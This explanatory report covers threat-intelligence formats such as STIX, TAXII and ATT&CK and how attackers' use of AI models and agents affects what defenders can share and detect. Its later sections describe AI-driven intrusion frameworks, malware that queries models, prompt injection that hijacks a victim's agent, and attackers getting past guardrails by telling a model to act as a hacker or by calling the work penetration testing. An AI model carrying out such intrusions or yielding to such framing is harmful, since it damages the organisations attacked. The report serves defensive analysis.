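# Sharing threat information about attackers who use AI

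## What threat-information formats are and how AI enters an attack

Cyber threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods that defenders have analysed so that they can act on it. For example, a company might find that several of its computers have downloaded malware from the same internet domain. Its security team writes a short record naming the domain and the malware, and puts it on a server shared with other firms in its industry. An hour later, a second company's software retrieves the record and blocks the domain, before anyone there has clicked on a link to it.

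Sharing threat information helps because attackers reuse the same attack against many targets, but each target observes only its own instance of it, as Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) point out in *A SoK for SoCs*, a survey of how organisations produce and share threat intelligence. The second company in the example could not have found the domain in its own logs, because the attack had not reached it yet.

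An hour is possible only if the second company's software can read the first company's record without a person translating it. Shared formats allow this, and the most important is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression). OASIS (2021), the standards body that maintains STIX, approved the current version, 2.1, on 10 June 2021, along with TAXII, a companion protocol for transmitting the records. Both grew out of specifications that the US Department of Homeland Security contributed. OASIS's *Introduction to Structured Threat Information Expression* describes the benefit as automated defences that deploy in "seconds versus hours or days".

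### How STIX describes an attack

A STIX record is a small graph whose nodes are objects and whose edges are the relationships between them. Each object is a block of JSON, a plain-text format that almost any software can read. The corrected standard, OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), sorts the objects by the kind of thing they describe.

Domain objects represent the concepts that analysts work with, such as a campaign, a threat actor, a piece of malware or a vulnerability. Another domain object, the indicator, is a pattern, such as a file hash or domain name, whose appearance in a system's data suggests an attack. *Grid-STIX* (Blakely and Karcz, 2025) counts 18 types of domain object. The standard also contains a nineteenth, the incident, but only as a stub with a name and description. OASIS advises anyone who needs more to build it as an extension.

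There are also 18 types of observable object, which record facts about a machine or a network, such as that a file existed, a process was running, or traffic passed between two addresses. They don't record who was behind the event or why. Analysts add that by connecting the observable to domain objects.

A relationship object links a source object to a target object and has a type, such as "uses", "targets" or "indicates". OASIS defines which types fit which pairs of objects, but producers may also create their own types. A sighting, which is a special kind of relationship, records that somebody has seen an indicator (or another domain object) and how many times.

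A bundle is a container that lets a sender share any collection of objects in one file. The objects in a bundle don't have to be related.

Describing the first company's discovery takes three objects. The example below leaves out the version number and the creation and modification times that OASIS requires on each object.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "indicator",
    "id": "indicator--5c0b1e7a-93d4-4f26-8a1b-2e7d60c4f913",
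    "name": "Download server for GreyKettle",
    "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'cdn-update.example']",
    "pattern_type": "stix",
    "valid_from": "2026-03-02T09:00:00Z"
  },
  {
    "type": "relationship",
    "id": "relationship--a84e6d15-2f3b-47c9-b0d2-6c95e1f3870a",
    "relationship_type": "indicates",
    "source_ref": "indicator--5c0b1e7a-93d4-4f26-8a1b-2e7d60c4f913",
    "target_ref": "malware--d17f3a92-6b08-4e5c-9c44-81ab5e20f7d6"
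  },
  {
    "type": "malware",
    "id": "malware--d17f3a92-6b08-4e5c-9c44-81ab5e20f7d6",
    "name": "GreyKettle",
    "malware_types": ["downloader"],
    "is_family": true
  }
]
```

The indicator's pattern matches any data in which a domain name has the value "cdn-update.example" (both this domain and the GreyKettle malware are invented). The next field specifies the pattern language, since an indicator can also hold a rule written for YARA or Snort, two widely used detection tools. The "valid_from" field gives the time the indicator becomes useful, and a producer can add an end date. An end date matters more when an attacker can have AI write new malware for each victim.

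The relationship points from the indicator to the malware and means that a match is evidence, possibly indirect, of that malware. OASIS also lets an indicator point to a campaign or a threat actor, for example because the people behind a campaign commonly use a certain server. The malware object describes what the defender is probably dealing with, here a whole family of programs rather than a single sample. The second company's firewall needs only the pattern, but its analysts need the relationship and malware objects to decide what else to look for.

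Many fields take their values from a fixed vocabulary, so that one firm does not write "Energy" where another writes "Energy Sector". Some of these vocabularies are closed, while open ones let a producer use its own word when none of the suggested ones fits. In the 2025 corrections, OASIS added "rust" to the programming languages for malware and "private-sector" to the types of threat actor. None of the listed changes concerns AI. A producer can fill bigger gaps by declaring an extension, as Blakely and Karcz did to describe attacks on power grids.

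### How records travel

TAXII is a protocol for exchanging STIX data between servers and clients over HTTPS, the encrypted connection that ordinary websites use. In OASIS's *TAXII Version 2.1* (2021), the basic unit is the collection, a store of threat data on a server. A client with permission can request objects from a collection or add new ones, and it can limit a request, for example to indicators added after nine o'clock. One server can host several sets of collections, which OASIS calls API roots, so a group of banks and a group of hospitals can use the same server without seeing each other's data. The operators decide who gets access and how long the server keeps an object.

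In version 2.1 of this protocol, a client receives a new record when it next checks the server. If the second company's software checks once an hour, it can receive the first company's discovery up to an hour late, even if the first company shared it immediately. OASIS has planned a second service, channels, through which a server would push new records to every subscriber, but version 2.1 only reserves the keywords for it.

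Many organisations share threat information through MISP, a free, open-source platform. CIRCL, a computer incident response centre in Luxembourg, leads its development. A team enters each incident or report as an "event" and lists the domains, file hashes and addresses involved. The software flags values that also occur in other events, and servers whose owners trust each other synchronise their events automatically. MISP stores data in its own format but can import and export STIX.

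Senders often want to limit how far a record spreads, and they do it with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels. RED restricts information to the individual recipients, AMBER to their organisations and to clients who need to know, and GREEN to the wider community of peers. CLEAR sets no limit. The labels depend on trust, since a careless recipient can still forward a RED record. In STIX, a sender can attach them to a whole object or to single fields. An OASIS illustration shows an indicator with a GREEN name, an AMBER description and a RED pattern, so the pattern, which a defender needs in order to block anything, is the most restricted field.

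### How ATT&CK names an attacker's methods

An attacker can replace a domain in minutes, so defenders also share descriptions of methods. For these they mostly use ATT&CK, a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. In ATT&CK, a tactic is a goal an attacker has at some point in an intrusion, such as Initial Access or Lateral Movement (getting from one machine in a network to others). A technique is a method of reaching that goal. Both have ID numbers. Lateral Movement is TA0008, and one of its techniques is T1021, Remote Services, which covers logging in to other machines through services meant for remote access. Some techniques have variants, such as T1021.001, which uses Microsoft's Remote Desktop Protocol.

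Vasan and colleagues describe an invented intrusion that shows how analysts can use the catalogue. An employee opens a PDF attached to an email. A script in the PDF downloads malware, which contacts the attacker's control server and starts scanning the company's internal network. It finds a database service with the Log4Shell flaw (a 2021 vulnerability in widely used logging software), exploits it and sends out gigabytes of data through an unusual port. An analyst would probably file the email under T1566 (Phishing), the scan under T1046 (Network Service Discovery) and the use of Log4Shell under T1210 (Exploitation of Remote Services). Even if another firm's logs contain none of the same domains or files, the firm can still test whether it would notice a similar scan.

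MITRE publishes ATT&CK as STIX data. Each technique is an "attack pattern", one of the 18 types of domain object, and carries its T-number as a reference. MITRE also serves the catalogue over TAXII 2.1, where Enterprise ATT&CK, the part about company networks, is one collection. A firm can therefore easily combine its own findings with the catalogue. If GreyKettle scans networks, the first company can record this by adding just one object, a "uses" relationship from its malware object to MITRE's object for T1046. Everyone who receives the record then refers to the same entry.

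Producing all this from the traces of an attack is slow work. In the intrusion that Vasan and colleagues describe, one tool flags the PDF, another the traffic to the control server and a third the internal scanning, and the logs are full of the victim's own machine names and addresses. Analysts have to separate the attacker's traces from normal activity, match the behaviour to techniques, remove whatever identifies the victim and convert the result into the format that the sharing channel requires. Of the 18 practitioners in five organisations whom Vasan and colleagues surveyed, 17 repeatedly had trouble keeping sensitive information out of shared records, 13 had trouble picking out the malicious indicators, 10 matching behaviour to standard techniques and 7 converting between formats. The sample is small, but in a larger measurement that they cite, 67% of security vendors analysed threats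 while only 17% shared what they learned. The one-hour example at the start assumes that a team has already done this work and was willing to publish the result.

### Three roles for AI

An AI system can itself be the target of an attack. For example, an attacker might plant false examples in the data a bank uses to train its fraud detector, so that the detector lets certain payments through. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues argue that current threat intelligence was not built for such risks, and they propose new types of indicators for the datasets, models and other artefacts that go into an AI system. MITRE's companion catalogue, ATLAS, mainly covers attacks of this kind.

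Attackers can use AI as an assistant. For example, a criminal has a chatbot write the email and the script inside the PDF, then runs the intrusion himself. Krawczyk and colleagues mention automated malware production, phishing messages that imitate official ones, and deepfakes among the ways attackers already use AI.

AI can also carry out the steps of an attack. The attacker uses an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take actions and respond to their results. The agent scans the network, finds the vulnerable database, exploits it and copies the data, while the person behind it may have chosen little more than the target.

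This report covers attackers who use AI as an assistant or as an operator. It discusses attacks on AI systems only where a format has to distinguish them from attacks that use AI. That distinction can be hard to make, because people call both "AI threats" and because a single incident can involve both. For example, an intruder who hides instructions in a document to hijack a company's AI agent has attacked an AI system. If the agent then copies files for the intruder, it has also become the operator.

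It can be hard for a victim to tell whether AI acted as an assistant or an operator in an attack. If a person carried out the Log4Shell intrusion by hand and an agent later repeated it somewhere else, both victims could find the same PDF, scan, flaw and unusual port in their logs. Their analysts would then write much the same STIX record and list the same ATT&CK techniques. That record is enough for blocking a domain, because a firewall rule works no matter who or what registered it. But a defender trying to predict how fast the next step will come, or whether the attacker could hit two hundred companies at once, would also want to know that an agent was at work.

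The people who built these formats do not seem to have planned for that. An early MITRE handout on STIX lists what organisations need to learn about their adversaries: who they are, what they want to achieve, and which techniques they have used over time and will probably use again. These questions work best for human attackers who have lasting aims and habits and use much the same tools on each victim. But a model can write different malware for each target, and an agent can choose each step based on the result of the last. The question is which parts of the formats still work when AI carries out some or most of an attack.

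## What an indicator can match when AI writes the malware

A firewall can act on an indicator's pattern alone, but the pattern helps a second company only if the attacker reuses something the first company saw. An attacker with an AI model doesn't have to reuse as much.

### What an indicator contains

Apart from the fields common to all objects, OASIS requires an indicator to have a pattern, a pattern type and a start time ("valid_from"). The end time ("valid_until") is optional, and an indicator without one never expires.

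Here are two more indicators for GreyKettle, the invented malware, shortened in the same way as before.

```json
[
  {
    "type": "indicator",
    "id": "indicator--0f6d2a94-7b1c-4e58-9a3e-c4d7185b60e2",
    "name": "GreyKettle sample",
    "pattern": "[file:hashes.'SHA-256' = '7c1e0f5b92a84d36e8b1c47f20d95a6371fe8c3b5d04a2967e6f18bc39d2705a']",
    "pattern_type": "stix",
    "valid_from": "2026-03-02T09:00:00Z"
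  },
  {
    "type": "indicator",
    "id": "indicator--b3927e51-48ad-4c06-8f7d-1e5a90c2d836",
    "name": "PDF reader starts a script, then a scheduled task appears",
    "pattern": "([process:parent_ref.image_ref.name = 'AcroRd32.exe' AND process:image_ref.name = 'wscript.exe'] FOLLOWEDBY [process:image_ref.name = 'schtasks.exe' AND process:command_line LIKE '%/create%']) WITHIN 300 SECONDS",
    "pattern_type": "stix",
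    "valid_from": "2026-03-02T09:00:00Z",
    "valid_until": "2027-03-02T09:00:00Z"
  }
]
```

A SHA-256 hash is a number computed from a file's contents, and changing a single byte gives a completely different number, so the hash pattern matches only one exact file. The behavioural pattern matches when a PDF reader starts the Windows script runner and something creates a scheduled task within the next five minutes. Malware commonly uses scheduled tasks to survive a restart. The pattern contains no hash, domain or address, so a rewritten GreyKettle would still match if it behaved the same way.

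The behavioural pattern is harder to use. The defender's software has to track which program started which and keep events for five minutes. An administrator's unusual script could also trigger it. OASIS lets a product conform to the pattern language at a basic level, without the operators that link separate events, so some products can't run this pattern.

People often confuse indicators with observables and sightings. Suppose the first company finds the file on a laptop. The observable records that a file with this hash existed, and a companion object called "observed data" records when the company saw it and how often. The indicator adds the claim that finding the file on other machines would suggest GreyKettle. A sighting records someone's belief that they have seen the indicator. OASIS also allows a sighting with a count of zero, which means the indicator did not turn up. Zero counts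 could be quite informative about AI-written malware. If fifty firms search for a hash for a month and all report zero, the attacker probably made that file for one victim.

The validity window suits some features better than others. A domain can pass to an innocent owner, so an end date prevents false matches. A malicious file stays malicious, but the chance of seeing it again falls over time, and the producer can only guess how fast. If the attacker uses a file only once, its hash is already useless when the first company publishes it.

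### The Pyramid of Pain

In 2013, the security researcher David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble they cause an attacker when defenders act on them. He called the ranking the Pyramid of Pain. The table lists its levels from the bottom up, with his word for how hard each feature is to replace.

| Level | Example | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | The SHA-256 hash of the GreyKettle file | Trivial: change one byte |
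| IP addresses | The address of a control server | Easy: switch to another server or a proxy |
| Domain names | cdn-update.example | Simple: register and set up another domain |
| Network and host artefacts | A file name the malware always leaves behind | Annoying: work out what gave the attack away and change it |
| Tools | GreyKettle itself | Challenging: find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
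| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Starting scripts from PDFs, then scanning the network | Tough: learn to work in a different way |

Bianco assumes the attacker wants to continue. Once defenders can detect a feature, the attacker has to replace it, and a shared indicator protects other organisations only until then. An indicator of something hard to replace therefore protects more of them for longer, and it makes more work for the attacker. Bianco doesn't rank indicators by accuracy. A hash almost never flags a harmless file, whereas the behavioural pattern above sometimes would, so defenders have good reasons to keep using both.

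Attackers had made hashes nearly useless before they began using AI. Tools that scramble malware into a different file for each victim have existed since the early 1990s, and Verizon's 2015 report on data breaches found that 70 to 90% of malware samples were unique to one organisation. For AI to change Bianco's argument, it would also have to make some indicator higher up the pyramid easy for attackers to change.

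### Malware that calls a model

At a press briefing, Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, described malware that Russian military intelligence had deployed. The malware contains no fixed commands and queries a language model as it runs on a victim's machine to determine its next step. According to Journal du Net's *C'est le calme avant la tempête*, this would make classic detection signatures largely ineffective.

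Her description fits PROMPTSTEAL. In November 2025, Google reported that PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTFLUX were the first malware it had identified that uses language models while running. PROMPTSTEAL contains fixed prompts for generating Windows commands that collect system information and documents. The commands can vary from run to run, so a signature for a particular command may fail. But the program containing the prompts is an ordinary file, so the hash of one copy will match every identical copy. Ukraine's computer emergency team, which calls the malware LAMEHUG, described versions that differed in how they sent out the stolen data, a kind of change that developers have always made to malware.

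PROMPTFLUX is malware designed to have Gemini, Google's model, rewrite its script so that antivirus products would not recognise it. If that worked, the hash of each version would be out of date as soon as the next one replaced it. In the sample that Google described, however, the developer had disabled the function that overwrites the script, and the malware still seemed to be in development. The sample shows what the developer was trying to build, but no defender had lost track of the malware because it rewrote itself.

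In two later cases, AI varies other parts of the attack. HONESTCUE, which Google described in February 2026, uses Gemini to generate the code that downloads and runs the next piece of malware. That code is no longer fixed, so defenders can't rely on matching it, although they may still be able to match hashes of the HONESTCUE program and whatever it downloads. PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to control Android phones, according to The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack*. The model chooses the actions, and the malware itself doesn't need to change.

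### Payloads for single use

The better evidence that AI undermines hashes comes from agentic offensive frameworks, ready-made software that directs AI agents through the stages of an intrusion. The best known is ARTEX, which a developer published on GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for testing a network's defences. It connects to whichever AI model the operator chooses. Infosecurity Magazine cites the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) as saying that such frameworks use language models to generate "single-use payloads on-demand" and adjust their tactics as an intrusion unfolds.

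*「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, a Japanese @IT article on GTIG's findings, describes an intrusion in which ARTEX logged in to a Linux business system with valid credentials and ran database commands. It then misused the database's logging function to create a web shell, a small script on a web server through which an attacker can run commands. When it hit errors, it rewrote its scripts and web shells and tried another way of running them. Successive web shells in the same intrusion could therefore have different hashes, so the hash of one might not match the next on the same server, let alone a web shell at another company.

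AI also makes indicators at other levels of the pyramid less useful. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that attackers who use ARTEX can and do vary their IP addresses and user agents (the text by which a program identifies itself to a web server) to get past simple signatures. In a case from the second quarter of 2026, the attacker's agents ran from the victim's own cloud account and rotated IP addresses without human help. Their traffic came from legitimate addresses, so another company that blocked those addresses might have cut off a real customer or supplier. Small tools also become easier to replace, since an agent that can write a new script during an attack doesn't have to find one and learn to use it.

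Indicators based on behaviour, the top level of Bianco's pyramid, have remained useful so far. Microsoft says that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques and relies on common penetration-testing tools. Google likewise says that the mechanics of intrusions "remain the same" and that attackers still get in through stolen credentials and unpatched systems. Bianco recommended in 2013 that defenders shift their effort from hashes and addresses to behaviour, and AI has made that advice more urgent.

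### What the frameworks leave behind

AI agents also leave traces that a careful human intruder would not. In November 2026, GTIG and Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, reported that agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave marks in traffic and code that make them easier to catch (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's account of the same report mentions "recognizable identifiers" and "code-level traces".

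An exposed server shows what these code traces can look like. It hosted a framework called exploit_agent, which compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, finds the flaw that the patch fixed, drafts an exploit and launches it. A configuration file contained comments in Russian, one of which labelled the keys to the language models "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". Defenders can easily search for text like this if it ends up somewhere they can look.

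Speed leaves clearer traces. The security company CrowdStrike found that intruders typing by hand issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). In one of the intrusions that @IT describes, ARTEX generated 27 events in 23 seconds while checking permissions in a victim's Amazon cloud account. In Microsoft's cloud, it wrote a test file to storage and deleted it within 330 to 400 milliseconds. Errors also suggested that several sub-agents had pursued the same goal and overwritten each other's work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also observed that agentic frameworks generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find.

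Google has turned these traces into detection rules for ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine describes them as "behavioral and volumetric rulepacks", without giving thresholds. A behavioural rule would match certain kinds or sequences of action. A volumetric rule would count actions over time and, judging by the published timings, could raise an alert when one account makes 25 permission checks in 30 seconds.

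STIX patterns can also count events, using qualifiers such as "REPEATS 25 TIMES WITHIN 30 SECONDS". But none of the 18 standard observables represents a call to a cloud provider's management interface, so to count those calls a producer has to define a new observable in an extension. The indicator can also contain a rule in Sigma, a common format for searching logs, instead of a STIX pattern.

As with any other indicator, how long these traces last depends on how much attackers lose by removing them. They lose nothing by changing a characteristic file name, and ARTEX's noise is partly a default setting, since the framework does nothing to hide its activity. Working more slowly is a real sacrifice in a single intrusion, but a smaller one for an attacker like Vapor Panda, a group linked to China that used a single ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. Agents could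 work at a human pace on each target and still cover far more targets than a human team. Both Google and the UK centre expect stealthier frameworks, so I.T. departments can't count on the noise lasting.

A match also has to come in time. GTIG saw attackers take about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access in one campaign, and as little as 15 minutes in the fastest case. An alert that an analyst reads hours later would be too late to stop such an intrusion.

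### Instruction files, framework names and stolen keys

Attackers usually write instructions for AI agents in plain text files. GTIG found a control server for a framework called "Recon", which automates reconnaissance and manages stolen credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks*, the server exposed files named AGENTS.md, KNOWLEDGE.md and agentic_vuln_research.md, and directories named .openclaw and memory. AGENTS.md is a common name for a file of standing instructions that an agent reads before it starts work. A memory directory typically stores what an agent has learned, so that it can continue in a later session.

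These files say far more about the attack than a hash would, since they can contain its plan. They make awkward indicators, however. Many companies that use AI coding agents have a harmless AGENTS.md in their own code, so a pattern with just that name would flag their developers. A hash of the memory files would stop matching whenever the agent wrote something new. It works better to combine a common name with a rare one, which a standard STIX pattern can do:

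```
[directory:contains_refs[*].name = 'AGENTS.md'
 AND directory:contains_refs[*].name = 'agentic_vuln_research.md']
```

This pattern matches any directory that contains both files. But the Recon files were on the attacker's server, so an ordinary victim would have nothing to match. The pattern would mainly help firms that scan the internet for exposed servers. Even they would have had to act quickly, because shortly after GTIG detected the directory, it became a working dashboard for more than 23,800 stolen secrets. Victims could use such a pattern when attackers run agents inside their systems, as in the cloud intrusion above.

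Attackers can also tamper with the instruction files of a victim's AI tools. A suspected North Korean cluster, which Google tracks as MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, edited the settings files of the coding assistant Claude Code in companies' code repositories, so that starting the assistant would download a backdoor. The file name and location are normal for every user of the tool, so the indicator has to match the contents, which it can do with a YARA rule inside it.

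An indicator can also match a framework's name, for instance in the text of a web page or in a tool's traffic. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX consoles in early November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, and the FBI has published indicators for the framework. Defenders can block the consoles' addresses until the operators move them. But iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that copies, localised versions and a commercial edition have circulated since the developer withdrew the code in October. Anyone who runs a copy can rename it. A match on the name also can't distinguish a criminal from a company testing its own defences, or one attacker from another.

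Malware that calls a model usually needs an API key, the credential that identifies a customer to the model provider. The provider's address is a poor indicator because legitimate software contacts it too, but a key inside malware is distinctive. The provider can also revoke the key, which disables every copy of the malware that relies on it. Revocation would be a strong defence if keys were scarce, but attackers with a supply of stolen keys can probably replace one about as easily as an IP address. The Recon server's secrets included keys for AI services, and The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon observed a campaign that used stolen keys to run the AI that hunted for more keys. Defenders also have to alert the provider or the owner before sharing a stolen key as an indicator, because otherwise every recipient would get a working credential.

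### Prompts as indicators

Since a model's output varies, defenders may do better to match what the attacker asks for. Thomas Roccia, a security researcher at Microsoft, has proposed the term "indicators of prompt compromise" for patterns in prompts that suggest somebody is misusing an AI system. He also developed NOVA, a rule format modelled on YARA. The following rule, invented for illustration, looks for requests like PROMPTFLUX's:

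```
rule SelfRewritingScript
{
  meta:
    description = "Request to disguise a script from antivirus"
  keywords:
    $lang = "VBScript"
  semantics:
    $evade = "rewrite this code so antivirus does not detect it" (0.6)
  condition:
    keywords.$lang and semantics.$evade
}
```

The keyword has to appear in the prompt. The semantic line matches any text close enough in meaning to the phrase, with a threshold of 0.6, so it can also catch a request in different words. A lower threshold finds more rewordings but also flags more innocent requests. NOVA rules can also include a question that a language model uses to judge the prompt.

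Standard STIX can express part of this. If the prompt is inside a malware file, a STIX pattern or a YARA rule can search the file's contents with a regular expression. STIX has no standard observable for a prompt that someone types into a chatbot or that an agent sends to its model, so a producer would need an extension. The pattern language can compare values and match wildcards and regular expressions, but it has no operator for similarity of meaning. STIX can still carry a whole NOVA rule, because the list of pattern types is open and a producer could add "nova" to it. dogesec, which publishes guides to STIX, names Sigma, Snort, Suricata, YARA and regular expressions among the types already listed. A recipient whose software doesn't support NOVA could store the indicator but not run it.

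The larger problem is that most defenders never see the attacker's prompts. They can extract prompts from captured malware such as PROMPTSTEAL, but when an agent runs on the attacker's server, the prompts normally go straight to the model. The model's provider can check them if it chooses, but the FBI found that attackers mostly connect ARTEX to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, partly because these showed no observable guardrails when attackers described the work as penetration testing. The exploit_agent server also used models that ran locally, so no provider could see those prompts. A provider that does check prompts still has to distinguish real students and security testers from attackers posing as them, and their prompts may be nearly identical.

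Sharing a prompt that gets a model to write malware is also riskier than sharing a hash, because recipients can reuse the prompt but can't reconstruct malware from its hash. A producer can reduce the risk by sharing a rule that describes the request instead of quoting it, or by marking the prompt AMBER or RED under the Traffic Light Protocol, though that marking means fewer defenders can use it.

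## How technique catalogues name the use of AI

Indicators based on behaviour have remained more useful than hashes and addresses. But two companies need the same name for a behaviour to share information about it, and most of those names come from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. MITRE began adding entries about AI in April 2024 and added more in both main releases of 2026.

### How a behaviour gets an entry

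MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as "grounded in real-world observations", so a method normally gets an entry only after a public report of attackers using it. MITRE's 2020 paper on the design of ATT&CK also allows methods from published offensive research if attackers are likely to pick them up.

MITRE calls the numbered variants of a technique sub-techniques. For example, T1588, Obtain Capabilities, covers getting hold of tools instead of building them, and its sub-technique T1588.005 covers exploits. A procedure, the level below both, is what one particular attacker did, such as buying a certain exploit from a certain broker. Procedures have no ID numbers, and in MITRE's STIX data each is a sentence or two in the description field of the "uses" relationship that links an attacker to a technique. Software can quickly find every group linked to T1588.005, but a person or a language model has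 to read the descriptions to learn how each group obtained its exploits.

A behaviour can be publicly reported long before it gets a catalogue entry. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), the entry for technique T1682, gives two procedures as evidence. APT42, a group linked to Iran, used language models to find official email addresses and research possible business partners. Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used them to identify think tanks, government bodies and experts to target. Microsoft had published the evidence on Kimsuky in February 2024, but MITRE didn't create the entry until March 2026. MITRE's editors also have to decide when a behaviour is distinct enough for its own entry, so a missing entry is weak evidence that attackers don't do something.

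An entry doesn't show that a behaviour is common, either. SCYTHE, which sells attack simulation software, correctly concludes from the new AI entries that attackers already use these methods in real attacks, but the two procedures under T1682 show only that two groups have used that technique.

### The entries up to version 19

The first AI entry was T1588.007, Artificial Intelligence, a sub-technique of Obtain Capabilities, next to Malware, Exploits and Digital Certificates. It covers getting access to generative AI tools such as language models, so a criminal who opens a chatbot account for an attack has used T1588.007 even if he never gets a useful answer. MITRE lists many things attackers can do with that access, including reconnaissance, writing simple scripts, translating phishing messages and disguising malicious code.

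Version 19 of ATT&CK, which MITRE released on 28 April 2026, added two techniques. One of them, Query Public AI Services (T1682), covers asking a public AI service who works at a possible target organisation, which technologies it uses, who its business partners are, or what embarrassing information exists about someone the attacker wants to extort. Searching websites directly falls under an older technique, Search Open Websites/Domains.

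T1683, Generate Content, covers making material that deceives people. One sub-technique covers written material, such as phishing emails and fake job advertisements, and the other covers audio, images and video. T1683 excludes malicious code and scripts, which belong under Develop Capabilities, according to the *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

Suppose the criminals behind GreyKettle ask a chatbot which firms use a certain accounting program and who works in their finance departments. They then have it write the phishing email and the script inside the PDF. Under version 19, opening the chatbot account is T1588.007, asking about the firms is T1682, writing the email falls under the written-material sub-technique of T1683, and writing the script falls under Develop Capabilities.

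| Entry | What it covers | What belongs elsewhere | Does it imply AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1588.007, Artificial Intelligence | Getting access to generative AI tools | Particular uses of the tools | Yes |
| T1682, Query Public AI Services | Asking AI services about possible targets | Searching websites directly | Yes |
| T1683, Generate Content | Making text, audio, images or video to deceive people | Writing malicious code | No |

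In the last row, "generate content" covers work done with or without AI, though many people would take it to mean generative AI. MITRE's text on written material includes content "authored manually, commissioned through third parties, or produced using AI-assisted tools", and its text on audio and video includes ordinary editing software. If GreyKettle's criminals had typed the email themselves, the record would contain the same ID.

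T1684, Social Engineering, also applies whether or not the attacker uses AI. This technique, another addition in version 19, covers manipulating people through any channel, and MITRE mentions AI-enabled voice calls as one way of doing it. A record that lists T1684 could describe a call made with a cloned voice or one made by a human speaking in their own voice.

Victims will rarely be able to report T1682, because the attacker asks the questions on a computer that the victim never sees. MITRE warns that this makes detection difficult. It advises defenders to look for related stages of the attack, such as the first attempt to get in, and to use defences that don't rely on "atomic indicators" (single values such as a hash or an address). As with other prompts, a model provider may be the only company that sees the questions.

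### What version 20 added

The AI entries in version 19 mostly concern preparation. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, also covers AI during the intrusion itself. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the main additions to Enterprise ATT&CK. Presumably, an AI-focused technique targets an AI system, and an AI-enabled technique uses AI to attack something else.

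MITRE ATT&CK v20 added prompt injection, according to 三村's *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (2026), published on a Japanese security news site. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets a language model to follow instructions that its owner didn't give. This works because the model receives its owner's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one stream of text. It can't reliably tell commands from data, as Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) explains. The technique targets an AI system, but the attacker doesn't need AI to use it and can type the instructions by hand.

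三村's article also lists theft of data by AI agents, which could belong to either group. A criminal's own agent might copy the files, which would be a use of AI, or the criminal might have hijacked the victim's agent. A third addition, theft of app-specific passwords to get around multi-factor authentication, doesn't depend on AI.

The AI entries are a small part of the catalogue. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April lists 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in Enterprise ATT&CK. The October release had 227 and 479, a net gain of nine entries across all subjects. MITRE has since published version 20.1.

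New entries also make trends harder to interpret. An analyst who wrote a record in 2025 could not cite T1682, which didn't exist yet. If more records cite AI techniques in 2027, some of the increase will come from the new labels rather than from growth in attackers' use of AI.

### What a campaign page keeps of the Mexican breach

Version 20 also added a campaign page for what MITRE calls "an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure". The Israeli company Gambit Security discovered the breach and published its first findings on 25 February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), an unknown person told Claude, Anthropic's model, in Spanish to act as an elite hacker, then had it look for vulnerabilities in government networks, write scripts to exploit them and work out how to automate data theft.

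Early reports described a theft of about 150 gigabytes. *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) counted ten government bodies and a financial institution as victims, and reported that the attack began with the tax authority and involved more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code. Gambit published its full report on 10 April, after a delay that gave the victims more time to respond. That report counted nine government organisations, dated the attack from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, and named a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* adds that the attacker used both tools throughout, for reconnaissance, running commands, exploit work and analysing the stolen data.

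The attacker also targeted a municipal water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. Dragos, an industrial security company, examined 350 artefacts from that intrusion and found that the vast majority were malicious scripts written by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026).

An ATT&CK campaign page has a name, ID, description, dates of the first and last known activity, any group MITRE links to the campaign, and tables of techniques and software. Some of Gambit's findings fit these fields easily, but most of what made the breach unusual does not.

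| Finding | Where it can go on a campaign page |
|---|---|
| Activity from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | First and last dates |
| Reconnaissance, commands, exploits | Technique table, with IDs |
| Nine government organisations | Description |
| Claude Code and GPT-4.1 | Description or procedure text, unless MITRE has a software entry for them |
| More than 1,000 prompts | Description, if at all |
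| Which steps the AI tools carried out | Procedure text, step by step |
| 350 artefacts, mostly AI-written scripts | A scripting technique, without the author |
| About 150 gigabytes stolen | Description, if at all |

The descriptions help human readers. Glexia's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* reproduces MITRE's page for GTG-1002, an earlier campaign in which attackers used Claude Code. The page's description explains that the attackers used agents to automate their operations. But an analyst can't query the database for all campaigns in which a model wrote most of the scripts. A search for "Claude" would find GTG-1002 but miss any page that says "a commercial AI tool" instead.

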